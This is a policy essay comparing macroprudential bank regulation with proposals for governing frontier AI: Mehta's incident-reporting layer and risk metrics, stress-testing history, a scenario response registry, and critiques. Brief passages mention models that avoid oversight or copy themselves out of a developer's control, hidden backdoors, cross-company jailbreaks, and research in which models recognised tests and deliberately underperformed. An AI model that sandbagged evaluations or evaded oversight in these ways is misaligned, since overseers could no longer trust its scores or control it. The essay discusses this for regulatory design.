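Financial regulators already have some power over shared suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that European Union rules treat technology suppliers to finance as critical infrastructure, and that Britain was expected to bring major AI providers under a similar regime by the end of 2026. These rules protect banks and their customers from a supplier's failure, but do not cover what AI developers do outside finance. The paper also argues that existing macroprudential tools deal with human failures, not failures that emerge when AI agents interact.

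### A reporting system for the whole industry

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a paper by Pranav Mehta of MATS Research in Berkeley for a workshop at a machine-learning conference, turns the general idea into a detailed design. The scheme covers the models that frontier developers use internally for research, testing and production. Developers often use their most capable models internally before they release them, and few laws apply at that stage. Starting there would also avoid a second set of rules for released products.

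Mehta sees two gaps in current oversight. People who discover a danger may have no way to make sure anyone acts on it, and nobody tracks dangers that build up across several companies. The first half of the scheme, called Layer A, mainly addresses the first gap. It adapts the Federation of American Scientists' 2024 early-warning proposal, which divides the work between finders, a coordinator and defenders.

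Finders are the people who test models, including companies' own staff, outside contractors, independent researchers and government evaluators. They would report four kinds of problem:

- abilities that could help an attacker, such as skill in hacking or in biology
- signs that a model acts outside human control, for example by copying itself or avoiding oversight
- security breaches, including theft of a model
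- failures of a model's training to instil the intended behaviour, such as hidden backdoors

Each report would use a standard form to describe where the company uses the model, the evidence, the state of its security and its scores on the three metrics described below, without revealing trade secrets. The coordinator, a government office, would rank the reports by how much damage the model could do, whether the breach was confirmed, and whether other companies had sent similar reports. It would then pass each report to one of four groups of defenders, which specialise in cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. The groups would include government evaluators and outside experts, and company staff would step aside from cases involving their own employer.

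The defenders would agree on responses in advance. They could cut a model off from a network, withdraw people's access to the model or warn other companies, and they would refer the most severe cases to the National Security Council, which advises the American president. In Mehta's example, two American agencies would together act as coordinator. The Bureau of Industry and Security would receive reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate them. Neither has the legal power to demand reports, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

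### Three metrics

The second half of the scheme, Layer B, determines how much protection each model needs. Mehta replaces the risk weights used in banking with three metrics.

Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR, estimates how much damage a model could do if it behaved badly:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means as much freedom to use tools, reach networks and work for long periods as any system in the industry has had. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, which compares the share of people and systems it could affect with that of the most widely used model. Because the score multiplies the three, a very capable model in a sealed environment would score close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum R for the most capable models and has the coordinator recalculate the score whenever a model's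 reach changes.

ECAR scores autonomy and reach against the industry's leader, so if every developer doubled the autonomy of its models in a year, the leading model would still score 1 and the others would keep their old scores. ECAR would rise only if the models had also used more computation. Mehta considers the moving scale appropriate for macroprudential purposes because it adjusts as the frontier advances. But it could hide an increase in risk across the whole industry, which is just what a macroprudential regulator wants to detect.

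Cumulative Red-Team Hours, or CRTH, measures how thoroughly experts have attacked the model to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming:

CRTH = the sum, over all evaluators, of h × ι × α

Here h is the number of hours an evaluator worked, ι (iota) is a weight of up to 1 for independence from the developer, and α (alpha) is a weight for access. α is 1 if the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings, 0.7 if the evaluator can retrain the model, 0.4 with generous outside access and 0.2 with ordinary outside access. A low score means that more about the model remains unknown, and Mehta requires a larger buffer for that uncertainty, but even a high score does not show that a model is safe.

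The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves under pressure. Evaluators give the model hostile prompts and long tasks, and check whether it keeps refusing dangerous requests, following its rules and using its tools with restraint. Mehta does not give a formula for combining these results.

A model with a high ECAR, a low ARS or too few weighted hours of testing would need a larger buffer. This buffer would consist of extra money, time and independent checking devoted to safety, and limits on how the developer may use the model, including isolation from networks, fewer tools, slower expansion to new users and compulsory audits. These measures could make a failure less likely or smaller, but unlike capital, they do not pay for a loss that has already happened.

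### A worked example

The paper's appendix applies the metrics to Model X, a hypothetical research assistant that about 400 staff use inside a leading AI company. It was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy score is 0.70 (plausible range 0.55 to 0.85) because it has many tools and a persistent memory but is not allowed to deploy code by itself. Its reach score is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25), which is higher than a sealed system's because the model can write to an automated build process that other products depend on.

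The central estimate is:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

Mehta bases the buffer on the top of each range instead:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it on the second figure but not on the first. The company had disclosed only part of what the model's tools could do, which widened the range for autonomy. Mehta uses this to show that secrecy should put a company at a disadvantage. The principle is sensible, but the range for reach matters more in this example. If the company disclosed everything about the tools and the evaluators settled on an autonomy score of 0.70, the result would be 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.25, or 5.25 × 10²⁵, and Model X would stay in the strictest tier. A reach score of 0.15 would move it out of that tier.

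Three groups have tested the model:

| Evaluator | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the model falls short by 412. The company's own team could close the gap with about 1,370 more hours, and the national institute could do it in 412 if it had full access. The weights count inside testing for less but don't require any outside testing, so a company could reach 1,000 with about 3,300 hours by its own staff, which is less than two years of full-time work for one person.

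Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. It refuses dangerous requests reliably when prompts are simple, but less reliably during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Because the model is in the top tier for potential damage and falls short on both other metrics, the company must block almost all outgoing network connections and stop the model from writing to the code-building process until an independent audit. The company also may not add users or tools, and it must pay for another round of independent evaluation.

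Mehta describes every threshold in the example as illustrative. The paper also has no rule for converting a combination of scores into a set of controls. Someone would have to judge, for instance, whether a model with good robustness and too little testing should lose its network access.

### The other borrowed tools

The metrics correspond to one of six parts of bank regulation that Mehta adapts for AI. Mehta attributes all six to Basel III, but resolution plans come from other post-2008 reforms, and the need for regulators to have technical expertise is not a Basel rule.

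| In banking | Mehta's version for AI | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Capital buffers based on risk weights | Safety buffers based on ECAR, CRTH and ARS | None |
| Surcharge for systemically important banks | Strictest rules for systemically important AI institutions | The EU AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when capabilities advance quickly | None |
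| Public disclosure of risks | Companies publish computing use, safety results and incident counts | Partial: EU rules and voluntary reports |
| Resolution plan, for winding down a failing bank without wider damage | Plan for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model | Partial: some companies' earlier promises to pause |
| Central banks' technical staff | Government unit that can check companies' claims | AI institutes and offices in Britain, the United States and the EU |

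A company would count as a systemically important AI institution if its failure or a break-in could harm the wider AI industry, whether because of its models' capabilities, its share of computing power or the number of other systems that rely on it. Its buffers would reflect its whole business as well as each model. Small developers and open-source projects would face little paperwork. Mehta does not offer a score for AI companies like the one the Basel Committee uses for banks.

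The intended AI counterpart to banks' resolution plans has become harder to find in practice. Mehta points out that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pausing under certain conditions, and that a new version in February 2026 replaced those commitments with roadmaps and risk reports. A developer planning for a model's shutdown would have to find out in advance which other systems depend on the model.

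Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index for the countercyclical part. Its counterpart in bank regulation is the credit-to-GDP gap, a reference figure that shows how far lending, relative to the size of the economy, has risen above its long-run trend. The surge index would measure how fast the combined ECAR of the systemically important developers had grown over a recent period. If combined ECAR rose from 4 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ in one quarter, for example, that part of the index would show 50% growth, whichever companies were responsible. Two faster indicators would supplement it: how many models had crossed preset dangerous-capability thresholds, and how quickly scores were rising on standard tests of AI agents. These might detect the general rise in autonomy that ECAR would miss.

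The coordinator would set the buffer and have to explain its decision publicly by reference to the index. It would be free to depart from the index because, as Mehta concedes, the index alone cannot show whether a surge is dangerous or harmless. The recent period would be a few weeks to a few quarters, much shorter than the cycles that bank regulators follow. A single dangerous test result could also tighten the controls immediately. When progress slowed, the requirements would relax. Mehta thinks this would help the scheme survive changes of government, which rules that only tighten might not do.

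### How much of the design is system-wide

Most of Layer B deals with individual companies. Evaluators calculate ECAR, CRTH and ARS for one model at a time, and each company writes its own shutdown plan and publishes its own figures. Mehta acknowledges this about the metrics and places the macroprudential part of the scheme in the industry-wide totals, the special tier for important companies, and the coordinator's search for patterns across companies.

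In that search the coordinator would track what companies have in common. Mehta lists shared model designs, overlapping training data, the same cloud providers, common tests and agent software, tools from the same suppliers, and staff who move between companies. These are the AI equivalents of the loans that banks make to one another and the securities they all own. The coordinator would raise an alarm if, for example, one type of jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to ignore its safety rules) worked at two or more companies within the same reporting period, or if several companies crossed a dangerous-capability threshold at about the same time. The incidents at Irregular fit this part of the design well, since the second company's report would have pointed to the shared contractor, although the first break-in would still have happened.

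However, the coordinator uses these connections to decide how to respond to a report, not to set the size of each company's buffer. To follow Borio's principle and be stricter with companies that contribute more to system-wide losses, the coordinator would need to know how likely companies are to fail together. None of Mehta's three metrics includes that. Five companies that built on the same base model and used the same testing contractor would get the same scores as five companies with nothing in common, as long as their models matched in computation, autonomy, reach, testing and robustness. The surge index would not distinguish the two groups either, because it only adds up the companies' totals.

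Correcting for this would require measurements that do not exist yet. Mehta notes that bank regulators needed decades of regular reporting before they could measure the connections between large banks, and presents Layer A as the way to start collecting similar data for AI. Until then, the claim that a central coordinator would see danger building up rests on its receiving reports from every company, not on any demonstrated ability to interpret them.

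### Gaming the metrics

Companies would have a reason to improve their scores without making their models safer. Mehta considers this the most important way the scheme could fail, and takes the remedy from banking. Banks that calculate their own risk weights have an incentive to choose flattering assumptions, so the Basel Committee limited how much they can gain by doing so. Under its later rules, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure that regulators' fixed weights would produce. For a bank with the median figures Baudino and colleagues reported, the floor would be 72.5% of 44%, or about 32% of total assets, so the bank could not use its own figure of 28%.

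Mehta proposes similar protections for AI. Evaluators would score autonomy and reach using written tables, so that any trained person would get the same result. Companies would publish both their own ECAR and the one from the tables, and a large difference would draw attention. Outside auditors could check the scores, and companies that misreported them would face penalties. Measuring over a period rather than on a single date would make a brief improvement less useful. Skipping tests would not save a company money, since too few weighted hours would lead to a larger buffer.

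These measures protect ECAR better than they protect the robustness score. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a standing set of tests, which may raise the score without making the model more reliable elsewhere. Mehta also cites research in which models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately underperformed. A written table does not help if the model behaves differently outside the test. Mehta responds by giving more weight to independent evaluators with deep access, but that weighting is part of CRTH and does not change how the robustness score is calculated.

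No government or company has tried the scheme, and the paper contains no experiments. Mehta wants to start with a pilot at one company, to help work out how to score autonomy and reach, and then stage exercises in which one team simulates a crisis and another responds. The scenarios would include an employee stealing a model and a sudden jump in capability at several companies. Observers would compare the new system with current practice, measuring how quickly people identified the problem, how many companies adopted the fix and how long an intruder went unnoticed. Mehta expects critics to say that the ratios and tiers would give false assurance, and replies that the pilots should calibrate the metrics and could prove them wrong. The exercises could show fairly directly whether the reporting layer speeds up a response. Testing whether a model that scores 6 × 10²⁵ is more dangerous than one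 that scores 3 × 10²⁵ would require records of actual failures, which the reporting layer would first have to collect.

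## The case for borrowing only some of the practices

Mehta's scheme depends on scores for autonomy, reach and robustness that nobody yet knows how to calibrate. A more modest proposal is to borrow the practices that developed around bank capital ratios, but not the ratios themselves. AI companies and governments would work through bad scenarios, compare what each would do, and repeat the exercise often enough to get good at it.

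In January 2026, British lawmakers asked for something similar for financial firms that use AI, though not for the companies that build it. *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised regulators for waiting to see what happens and suggested they start by testing the effects of an AI-driven market shock. Such a test requires a scenario and the firms' cooperation, but not a measure of how dangerous each model is.

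### When bank tests were informative

In a case study written for Microsoft, Judge argues that the benefits of bank stress tests depend on the conditions in which regulators run them. In 2009 the examiners could base their scenario on the hardships the economy was already going through, so they did not have to imagine a crisis.

Judge (2020), in *Stress Testing During Times of War*, adds that investors feared the worst where they lacked information, so accurate figures tended to calm them. The test also changed the banks themselves by forcing weak ones to raise capital.

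Europe's 2010 stress test had much less effect. It covered 91 banks in 20 countries, which held about 65% of the European banking system's assets, but markets barely reacted to the results. Several banks that passed later got into trouble. One explanation, Judge writes, is that European regulators had no authority to recapitalise banks on a large scale. It was widely known that reporting the results honestly could have set off a crisis they could not contain.

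Judge uses Japan as an example of a government providing money without getting better information. The government put capital into banks in 1998 but kept relying on the banks' own optimistic assessments of their loans. Regulators did not make their own, more pessimistic estimates and force banks to deal with the bad loans until the early 2000s. Judge concedes that in Japan, as in America, regulators produced the new information and forced the repairs together, so the effects are hard to separate.

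AI evaluators can easily end up in the same position as the European regulators. Suppose a government institute finds a serious flaw in a model that thousands of businesses rely on, and neither the developer nor the businesses can quickly replace it. Publishing the flaw would help attackers, but keeping quiet would leave users exposed. The institute would have good reason to avoid looking for such flaws unless somebody had already prepared a remedy.

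### After the tests became routine

Regulators can use the first losses in a crisis to decide where to look, but they have no such guide in calm periods. Judge acknowledges doubts about whether tests in calm periods reveal anything new, but she supports regular testing anyway, partly because it gives agencies practice. Agencies that have run tests together know each other's data and methods, so they can more easily design a new test when a crisis starts.

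Stress tests can also become routine. Tarullo (2024) quotes a 2019 warning from Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, that tests which do not evolve risk becoming "a compliance exercise, breeding complacency". Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that the results of the American tests had become predictable, according to CAIA, an association for investment professionals. A predictable result can still justify a capital requirement, but regulators learn very little from it.

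Feldberg and Metrick propose different tests for what they call peacetime. Supervisors would use severe scenarios to learn about emerging risks, including risks outside the banks, and would pay more attention to how well each bank manages its risks. They would be wary of forcing sudden changes in one bank's capital. Advocates of partial borrowing want something similar for AI, but Feldberg and Metrick would still use the results to help set the countercyclical buffer for the whole system.

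### Microsoft's lessons

Microsoft published Judge's study in 2025 with seven others, on fields including medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. The company grouped bank stress testing with cybersecurity testing because what is tested in both depends heavily on a changing environment. It considers testing in such fields more adaptive, and says the tests may serve more to produce insights about risk than to trigger enforcement.

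That description fits the Bank of England's system-wide exercise, which set no requirements, but it fits the main American test badly, since a worse result there normally means a larger buffer. By Judge's own account, a regulator usually makes a bank that does poorly build up capital by paying out less to shareholders. Microsoft also has an interest in the matter, because it develops AI, and tests that produce insights rather than obligations will generally burden a developer less. Microsoft also helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as its policy director Amanda Craig Deckard mentions in the first episode of the company's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025).

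Craig Deckard's team had hoped that one of the eight fields would settle part of the question, but decided the day after the workshop that none applied perfectly. In the closing episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, she asked for tests that measure a well-defined risk, follow an agreed method and give results that other people can interpret. She also wanted more testing of AI systems in the settings where people use them, because most effort so far had gone into testing models before release.

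Bank stress tests are a fairly good precedent for repeatedly testing AI systems that are already in use. A supervisor tests a working bank, with its current loans and trading positions, and tests it again a year or two later. Drug regulation shows the risk of requiring such tests without funding their enforcement. Craig Deckard reports that companies do not always carry out the follow-up tests that regulators require after approval, partly because regulators have limited resources to enforce them.

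### The warning from credit ratings

Before 2008, private companies did much of the testing that investors relied on. Credit rating agencies graded securities by how likely they were to default, and American regulators had been writing those grades into their rules since the 1970s, so some investors could buy only highly rated securities. The banks that created mortgage securities chose the agency and paid for the rating. A few large banks controlled most of this business, and an agency that was too strict could lose it. The banks also knew how the agencies' models worked and could adjust a security until it got the grade they wanted. Many securities with the highest grade later suffered heavy losses.

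AI developers likewise choose and pay many of the outside contractors who test their models, and decide how much access to give them. But companies that issue ordinary bonds also pay for their own ratings, and those ratings held up much better in the crisis than the ratings of mortgage securities, so payment alone does not explain the failure. Mortgage securities were also harder to understand, had a shorter track record, and came from a handful of powerful customers. AI testing resembles that market more than the market for ordinary bonds, so the comparison is a reasonable warning, though it rests on a single episode.

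Keeping test questions secret is one defence against gaming, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them, much as banks built securities to fit the rating models. A discussion of bank tests for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) generally recommends more disclosure, but adds that disclosure can be excessive because banks behave strategically.

Public testers don't have the payment problem, but they have another reason to be lenient. David Aikman, a former Bank of England economist, notes in another essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) that the authorities that run stress tests usually also supervise the banks, so a bad result would suggest that they had let weaknesses build up. He contrasts them with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which does not supervise banks. Its October 2020 test found that about 30% of the world's systemically important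 banks would fall below a capital ratio of 8%. The IMF used its own scenario, so the contrast is only suggestive. An AI institute that both approved a model and later tested it in use would face the same conflict.

Voluntary industry practices often become law because they give busy officials something to copy. Banks ran their own stress tests in the 1990s, before international standards required them, and regulators later built on those methods. In AI, several developers wrote voluntary safety policies from 2023 onwards, and a 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish similar documents. The experts Microsoft consulted warned that early choices about testing are hard to reverse, so weaknesses in today's voluntary tests could last a long time.

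The history of stress testing gives less clear evidence on whether reform has to wait for a disaster. American officials designed and ran the 2009 test in about three months, which would have been hard to imagine in a calm year. But banks and regulators had already been developing stress tests for more than a decade, and countries agreed on the first two Basel accords without a crisis on the scale of 2008. The crisis better explains why the tests became public, simultaneous and binding than why they were developed.

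### Filing plans before a crisis

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that those governing AI cannot wait for a disaster to learn how to cooperate. Developers' safety policies set out what will make a company tighten its own safeguards or hold back a model. They give little guidance on what other organisations should do if prevention fails, and they treat each type of hazard separately. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation is. In another, a cyberattack disables the safety systems of biological laboratories.

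Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file a plan for the scenarios that concern them, stating:

- what evidence would make them act
- what they would do
- what resources they have committed to doing it

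The filings would be dated and follow a standard format, so that reviewers could compare them and look for gaps and overlaps. The scenarios could be widely available while the plans stayed restricted. Drills and real incidents would show where the library needed changes.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a stolen model is running on rented servers. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to shut the servers down within an hour, but the provider plans to investigate for two days before cutting off any paying customer. Each plan looks sensible by itself, and only someone who reads both will see that the model would stay online for two days. The Bank of England found the same kind of gap between funds and banks in its system-wide exercise.

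Mengesha takes the design mostly from outside banking. American law gives each critical industry a lead agency that brings its companies together. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The nuclear industry has a common scale for rating the severity of accidents, which helps people avoid arguing about terms during an emergency. These arrangements took decades to develop, and AI incidents fit less neatly into categories than outbreaks or reactor accidents do.

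Part of the argument rests on experiments in which players had to jointly contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough, even though they all would have preferred to succeed. Mengesha concludes that organisations need to see each other's intended responses. The experiments only partly support this, because the players were missing the location of the danger point, which a registry of plans would not reveal.

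Mengesha also lists ways the registry could fail. The panel might choose scenarios that are too narrow, companies might file plans they have no means or intention of carrying out, and everyone might mistake a complete set of documents for readiness. Companies and agencies might also try to influence which scenarios count. Mengesha therefore recommends a small pilot within one country or between two allies, with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises. This would need less new measurement than Mehta's scheme, and a drill would show quite soon whether the plans work together.

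### Comparing policies without probabilities

Mengesha also recommends robust decision making, a method associated with RAND, an American research institute. Analysts use a computer model to work out how several candidate policies would each perform in hundreds of plausible futures, without first deciding how likely each future is. They then look for what the bad outcomes have in common, change the policies and run the model again. In ordinary planning, they would start with a forecast and look for the policy that suits it best.

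One way to compare the results is by regret, which is the cost of a policy in a given future minus the cost of the best available policy in that future. The table shows an invented example. Each cost includes the price of the policy and the damage that still occurs, and the regret is in brackets.

| Policy | No serious failure | Failure that better tests would catch | Missed failure at one company | Missed failure at several companies | Largest regret |
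|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | 10 (0) | 15 (0) | 60 (20) | 200 (120) | 120 |
| More backup systems | 20 (10) | 40 (25) | 40 (0) | 80 (0) | 25 |
| Some of each | 25 (15) | 30 (15) | 50 (10) | 90 (10) | **15** |

The mixed policy never has the lowest cost, but it always comes close. To minimize average cost, a planner would need to estimate the probability of each future. If only the first and fourth futures were possible, more testing would have the lowest average cost when the chance of the fourth was below about 8%, and backup systems would have the lowest above that. Someone who put the chance at 5% and someone who put it at 20% would choose different policies, but they could still agree that the mixed policy limits regret.

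The method still requires judgement. If the analysts had left out both futures in which tests miss the failure, more testing would have had no regret. Leaving a future out has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Analysts also have to estimate the damage for each option in each future, and for AI those estimates would be rough.

### From a rehearsal to spare capacity

In the table, backup systems reduce the damage because somebody has paid for them. A rehearsal alone does not reduce the damage. It might show that a hospital could not schedule operations for a week if its AI supplier failed, but patients would be no safer until the hospital trained staff to work without the system or arranged another supplier.

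Bank regulators often require banks to raise capital when a stress test finds they have too little. After the 2009 test, ten banks still needed $74.6 billion of capital and had about six months to raise it. Exploratory exercises don't impose such demands, but the banks that take part must still meet their ordinary capital requirements. AI developers have no equivalent requirements, so a rehearsal that produced only a report would leave them no better able to withstand a failure.

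Mengesha suggests some ways to close this gap. Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or government contracts. Companies might also post a bond or buy insurance, and lose the money if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. The registry's scores could also influence capital requirements. Mengesha does not say how large the bonds would be or what capital would mean for an AI developer, and answering those questions would require much of the measurement that partial borrowing was supposed to avoid. The bond would also penalise only broken promises, so a company could protect its money by promising very little. It would then build the missing capacity only if the registry's rewards were worth more than the cost, or if a regulator could order it to.

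## The case that bank regulation is a poor guide

AI regulators who copied bank regulation, or only its drills, would be relying on its record in banking. Sceptics raise two independent doubts. The first is that bank regulation is less system-wide and less proven than its admirers think. The second is that even a sound banking regime would not carry over to AI. Two law professors who want more macroprudential regulation of banks give the fullest statement of the first doubt. Much of the second comes from Mehta, who wants a version of macroprudential regulation for AI.

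### Bigger versions of older rules

In *The Macroprudential Myth*, Kress and Zhang (2024), both former Federal Reserve lawyers, argue that most of the tools adopted after 2008 are "supersized" versions of existing rules for individual companies. Capital requirements, for example, are decades older than the crisis. Basel III, by their account, raised the common equity that banks generally need from an effective 2% of risk-weighted assets to 7%, counting the conservation buffer, but the requirement still protects each bank individually.

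They say the same of the American stress test, because it starts with a recession from outside the banking system and leaves out how banks react to one another. The test may even have made the system more fragile. Kress and Zhang cite research by Priyank Gandhi and Amiyatosh Purnanandam, who found that tested banks became more correlated with one another than untested banks did, probably because the Fed assessed them all with the same models and they moved into assets that fared well in those models.

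Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed voted 6–1 in September to seek public comment on its stress-test scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years. Neither change makes the tests account for how banks react to one another, and opening the models to comment may make it easier for banks to build portfolios that suit the models. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues that averaging, which begins with the 2028 tests, will make capital requirements less volatile without making banks less fragile.

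Kress and Zhang place two other tools closer to the macroprudential ideal. The surcharge for systemically important banks rises with a bank's connections to others. But when the Fed set its size, it assumed that a bank with twice the score would do twice the damage if it failed, while acknowledging that the damage would probably more than double. The countercyclical buffer is system-wide in principle, but the Fed never raised it above zero between adopting it in 2013 and the article's publication, despite the long expansion of the 2010s. Fed chair Jerome Powell said in 2021 that the Fed doubted it could always pick the right moment. Kress and Zhang also suspect a political reason, because a higher buffer may slow lending immediately while its benefits arrive at an unknown later date. This is partly an American problem, since other countries do use the buffer. The Czech National Bank, for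 instance, has kept its rate at 1.5%.

### What a system-wide rule looks like

Only two of the reforms that Kress and Zhang examine fully meet their standard. One limits how much any single company can owe a large bank through loans and derivatives combined (derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). The limit is 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, or 15% when one of the largest American banks deals with another bank of global importance. If the example bank from the first section had Tier 1 capital of 60 and faced the stricter limit, another giant bank could owe it at most 9, so it would survive even if that bank failed and repaid nothing.

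The other requires certain derivatives to be traded through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides. If one side defaults, the clearing house still pays the other, and its members share any remaining loss. About 15% of swaps, a common type of derivative, went through clearing houses in 2007. By the end of 2021, the figure was 78% for swaps on interest rates and 62% for swaps that insure against default. Some critics think this has mostly moved the danger into the clearing houses.

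Kress and Zhang think regulators still miss risks that arise when several banks hold the same positions, as they did before the collapse of Archegos in 2021. Archegos, a private investment firm, made large bets on a few companies' shares through contracts with several banks, including Credit Suisse, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and UBS. If the shares rose, the banks would owe Archegos money, so they bought the same shares to cover themselves. Each bank appeared well protected. But when the share price of ViacomCBS, Archegos's biggest bet, fell by more than 25%, Archegos ran out of cash and many of the banks sold at once. That pushed prices down further for the banks that had not yet sold. The banks lost more than $10 billion in total, over half of it at Credit Suisse. Kress and Zhang find similar blind spots behind the bank failures of 2023.

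Kress and Zhang say the post-2008 rules "undoubtedly improved" on what came before and made the financial system more stable, and they want strong company-level rules to remain its foundation. Other critics would rather raise ordinary capital requirements sharply and keep everything else simple. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig have proposed that owners fund 20 to 30% of a bank's total assets. Kress and Zhang answer that no rule about one bank's capital could have revealed that several banks depended on selling the same shares.

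Their article is therefore a warning about which parts of bank regulation to copy. Mehta classes capital buffers and stress tests as company-level tools and borrows two others to cover the whole system, the countercyclical buffer and the special tier, but Kress and Zhang consider those two incomplete. None of the six mechanisms Mehta adapts is an exposure limit or a clearing house. For example, an AI exposure limit might cap the share of a hospital's critical work that depends on one developer's models. Like capital, the limit would help whatever caused the failure, and nobody would have to estimate how likely the failure was.

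### Risk that the system creates

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has a more basic worry, that regulators' data come mostly from the wrong periods. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) is about how financial authorities should use AI themselves. It notes that a typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis in only one year out of 43, so a regulator with 43 years of national records would expect to find one crisis year in them.

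Looking at more countries helps less than it might, because crises differ in their details. Danielsson and Uthemann think all crises share three underlying causes: heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets when trouble starts, and a system so opaque that its members stop trusting one another. But these causes are too general to help a supervisor decide where to look. In 2008 much of the damage came through risky mortgages packed into complex securities, and the authorities didn't learn which data would have mattered until the losses had begun. Also, if regulators see a crisis coming and prevent it, it never enters the record, so the crises that do happen are the ones that surprised them.

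The other difficulty is that people in markets react to one another. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, compare ordinary risk models to a gambler studying a roulette wheel, where nobody's bet changes the result. They think a financial crisis is more like poker, where players respond to each other. Their main example is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed violently on its opening day in 2000. Each small sideways movement made the pedestrians adjust their balance at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further and made them adjust again. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until there were 156 people on the bridge, and then ten more made it much worse. Tests with only small crowds would have given engineers no reason to worry.

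A safety rule can synchronise banks in the same way. Suppose that 20 banks each own 200 of the same bond, and that a rule forbids any bank to risk losing more than 10 on a bad day, as estimated from recent price movements. At first the estimated fall on a bad day is 5%, so every bank is exactly at its limit. Then bad news raises the estimate to 6.25%, and each bank must cut its holding to 160, since 6.25% of 160 is 10. One bank selling 40 would barely move the price, but 20 banks sell 800 between them and the price drops. Because the estimate uses recent prices, this drop raises it to, say, 8%, and each bank must cut again, to 125. (This ignores the lower value of the bonds they keep.) By obeying a sensible limit, the banks have together caused the losses that it was meant to contain.

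Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin (2001), in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, simulated a market in which limits like this were widespread. In the simulation, prices were lower and more volatile than without the limits, and slumps were deeper and lasted longer. Something similar happened in the stock market crash of October 1987, though investors then were following a trading strategy, not a regulation. Investors with about $100 billion of shares, roughly 3% of the market, used programs that required them to sell as prices fell. In the three trading days before the crash, the programs called for about $12 billion of sales, but investors managed only about $4 billion, so many were still waiting to sell when the market opened on the Monday. Regulators know about the problem, and in 2002 Britain's Financial Services Authority relaxed a solvency test for life insurers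 to avoid forcing them to sell shares into a falling market.

Danielsson's argument is a serious objection to rules that depend on measured risk, but a much weaker one to a fixed buffer. If the next crisis will not resemble the last one, that is a reason to want capital that can absorb any kind of loss. The argument also leaves open how far AI failures are self-reinforcing. In the bond example, every sale moves a price that all 20 banks are watching. AI developers have no such common signal, though a public safety score could become one. If a popular model's score fell below an official threshold, thousands of customers might switch to the same rival within a week and leave the economy more dependent on a single model than before. Mehta expects developers to react too, by racing past a capability milestone before stricter rules apply or by hiding their progress. Mehta therefore proposes gradual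 increases in the requirements and strong audit powers.

### Ratios without anything to measure

The second doubt, that a robustness score is not comparable to bank capital, would remain even if bank regulation worked perfectly. An auditor can check the example bank's capital of 60 against its accounts, and the figure is the loss the bank can absorb. A model with a robustness score of 0.75 has passed some set of tests to some degree. It does not follow that the model will behave well 75% of the time in use, or that any particular amount of harm can occur before the model fails.

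Mehta lists several ways AI differs from banking. AI has no accounts that must balance, so "AI capital" is harder to verify than bank capital. Banks' trading partners continually reprice the risk of dealing with them, but nobody does this for AI developers. AI capabilities can change within weeks, which gives supervisors less time to think. If the buffers failed, no central bank could step in. The resulting objection, as Mehta states it, is that the proposed scores are estimates built on other estimates, so a scheme full of ratios and tiers could look rigorous without the conditions that make such tools work, and so give false assurance.

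A score that gives false assurance can be worse than no score, because people act on it. A hospital might stop checking the work of a model in a low-risk tier, and a regulator might spend its limited time elsewhere. Credit ratings and capital ratios both gave false assurance in banking before 2008, even though accounts were audited.

Mehta replies that the scheme borrows what each banking tool does, not its form, and that the scores are a first attempt at measurement, which pilots would calibrate and could show to be wrong. Bank regulators also work with imperfect numbers. Risk weights are estimates, and regulators cannot use the credit-to-GDP gap to tell a dangerous lending boom from a healthy one.

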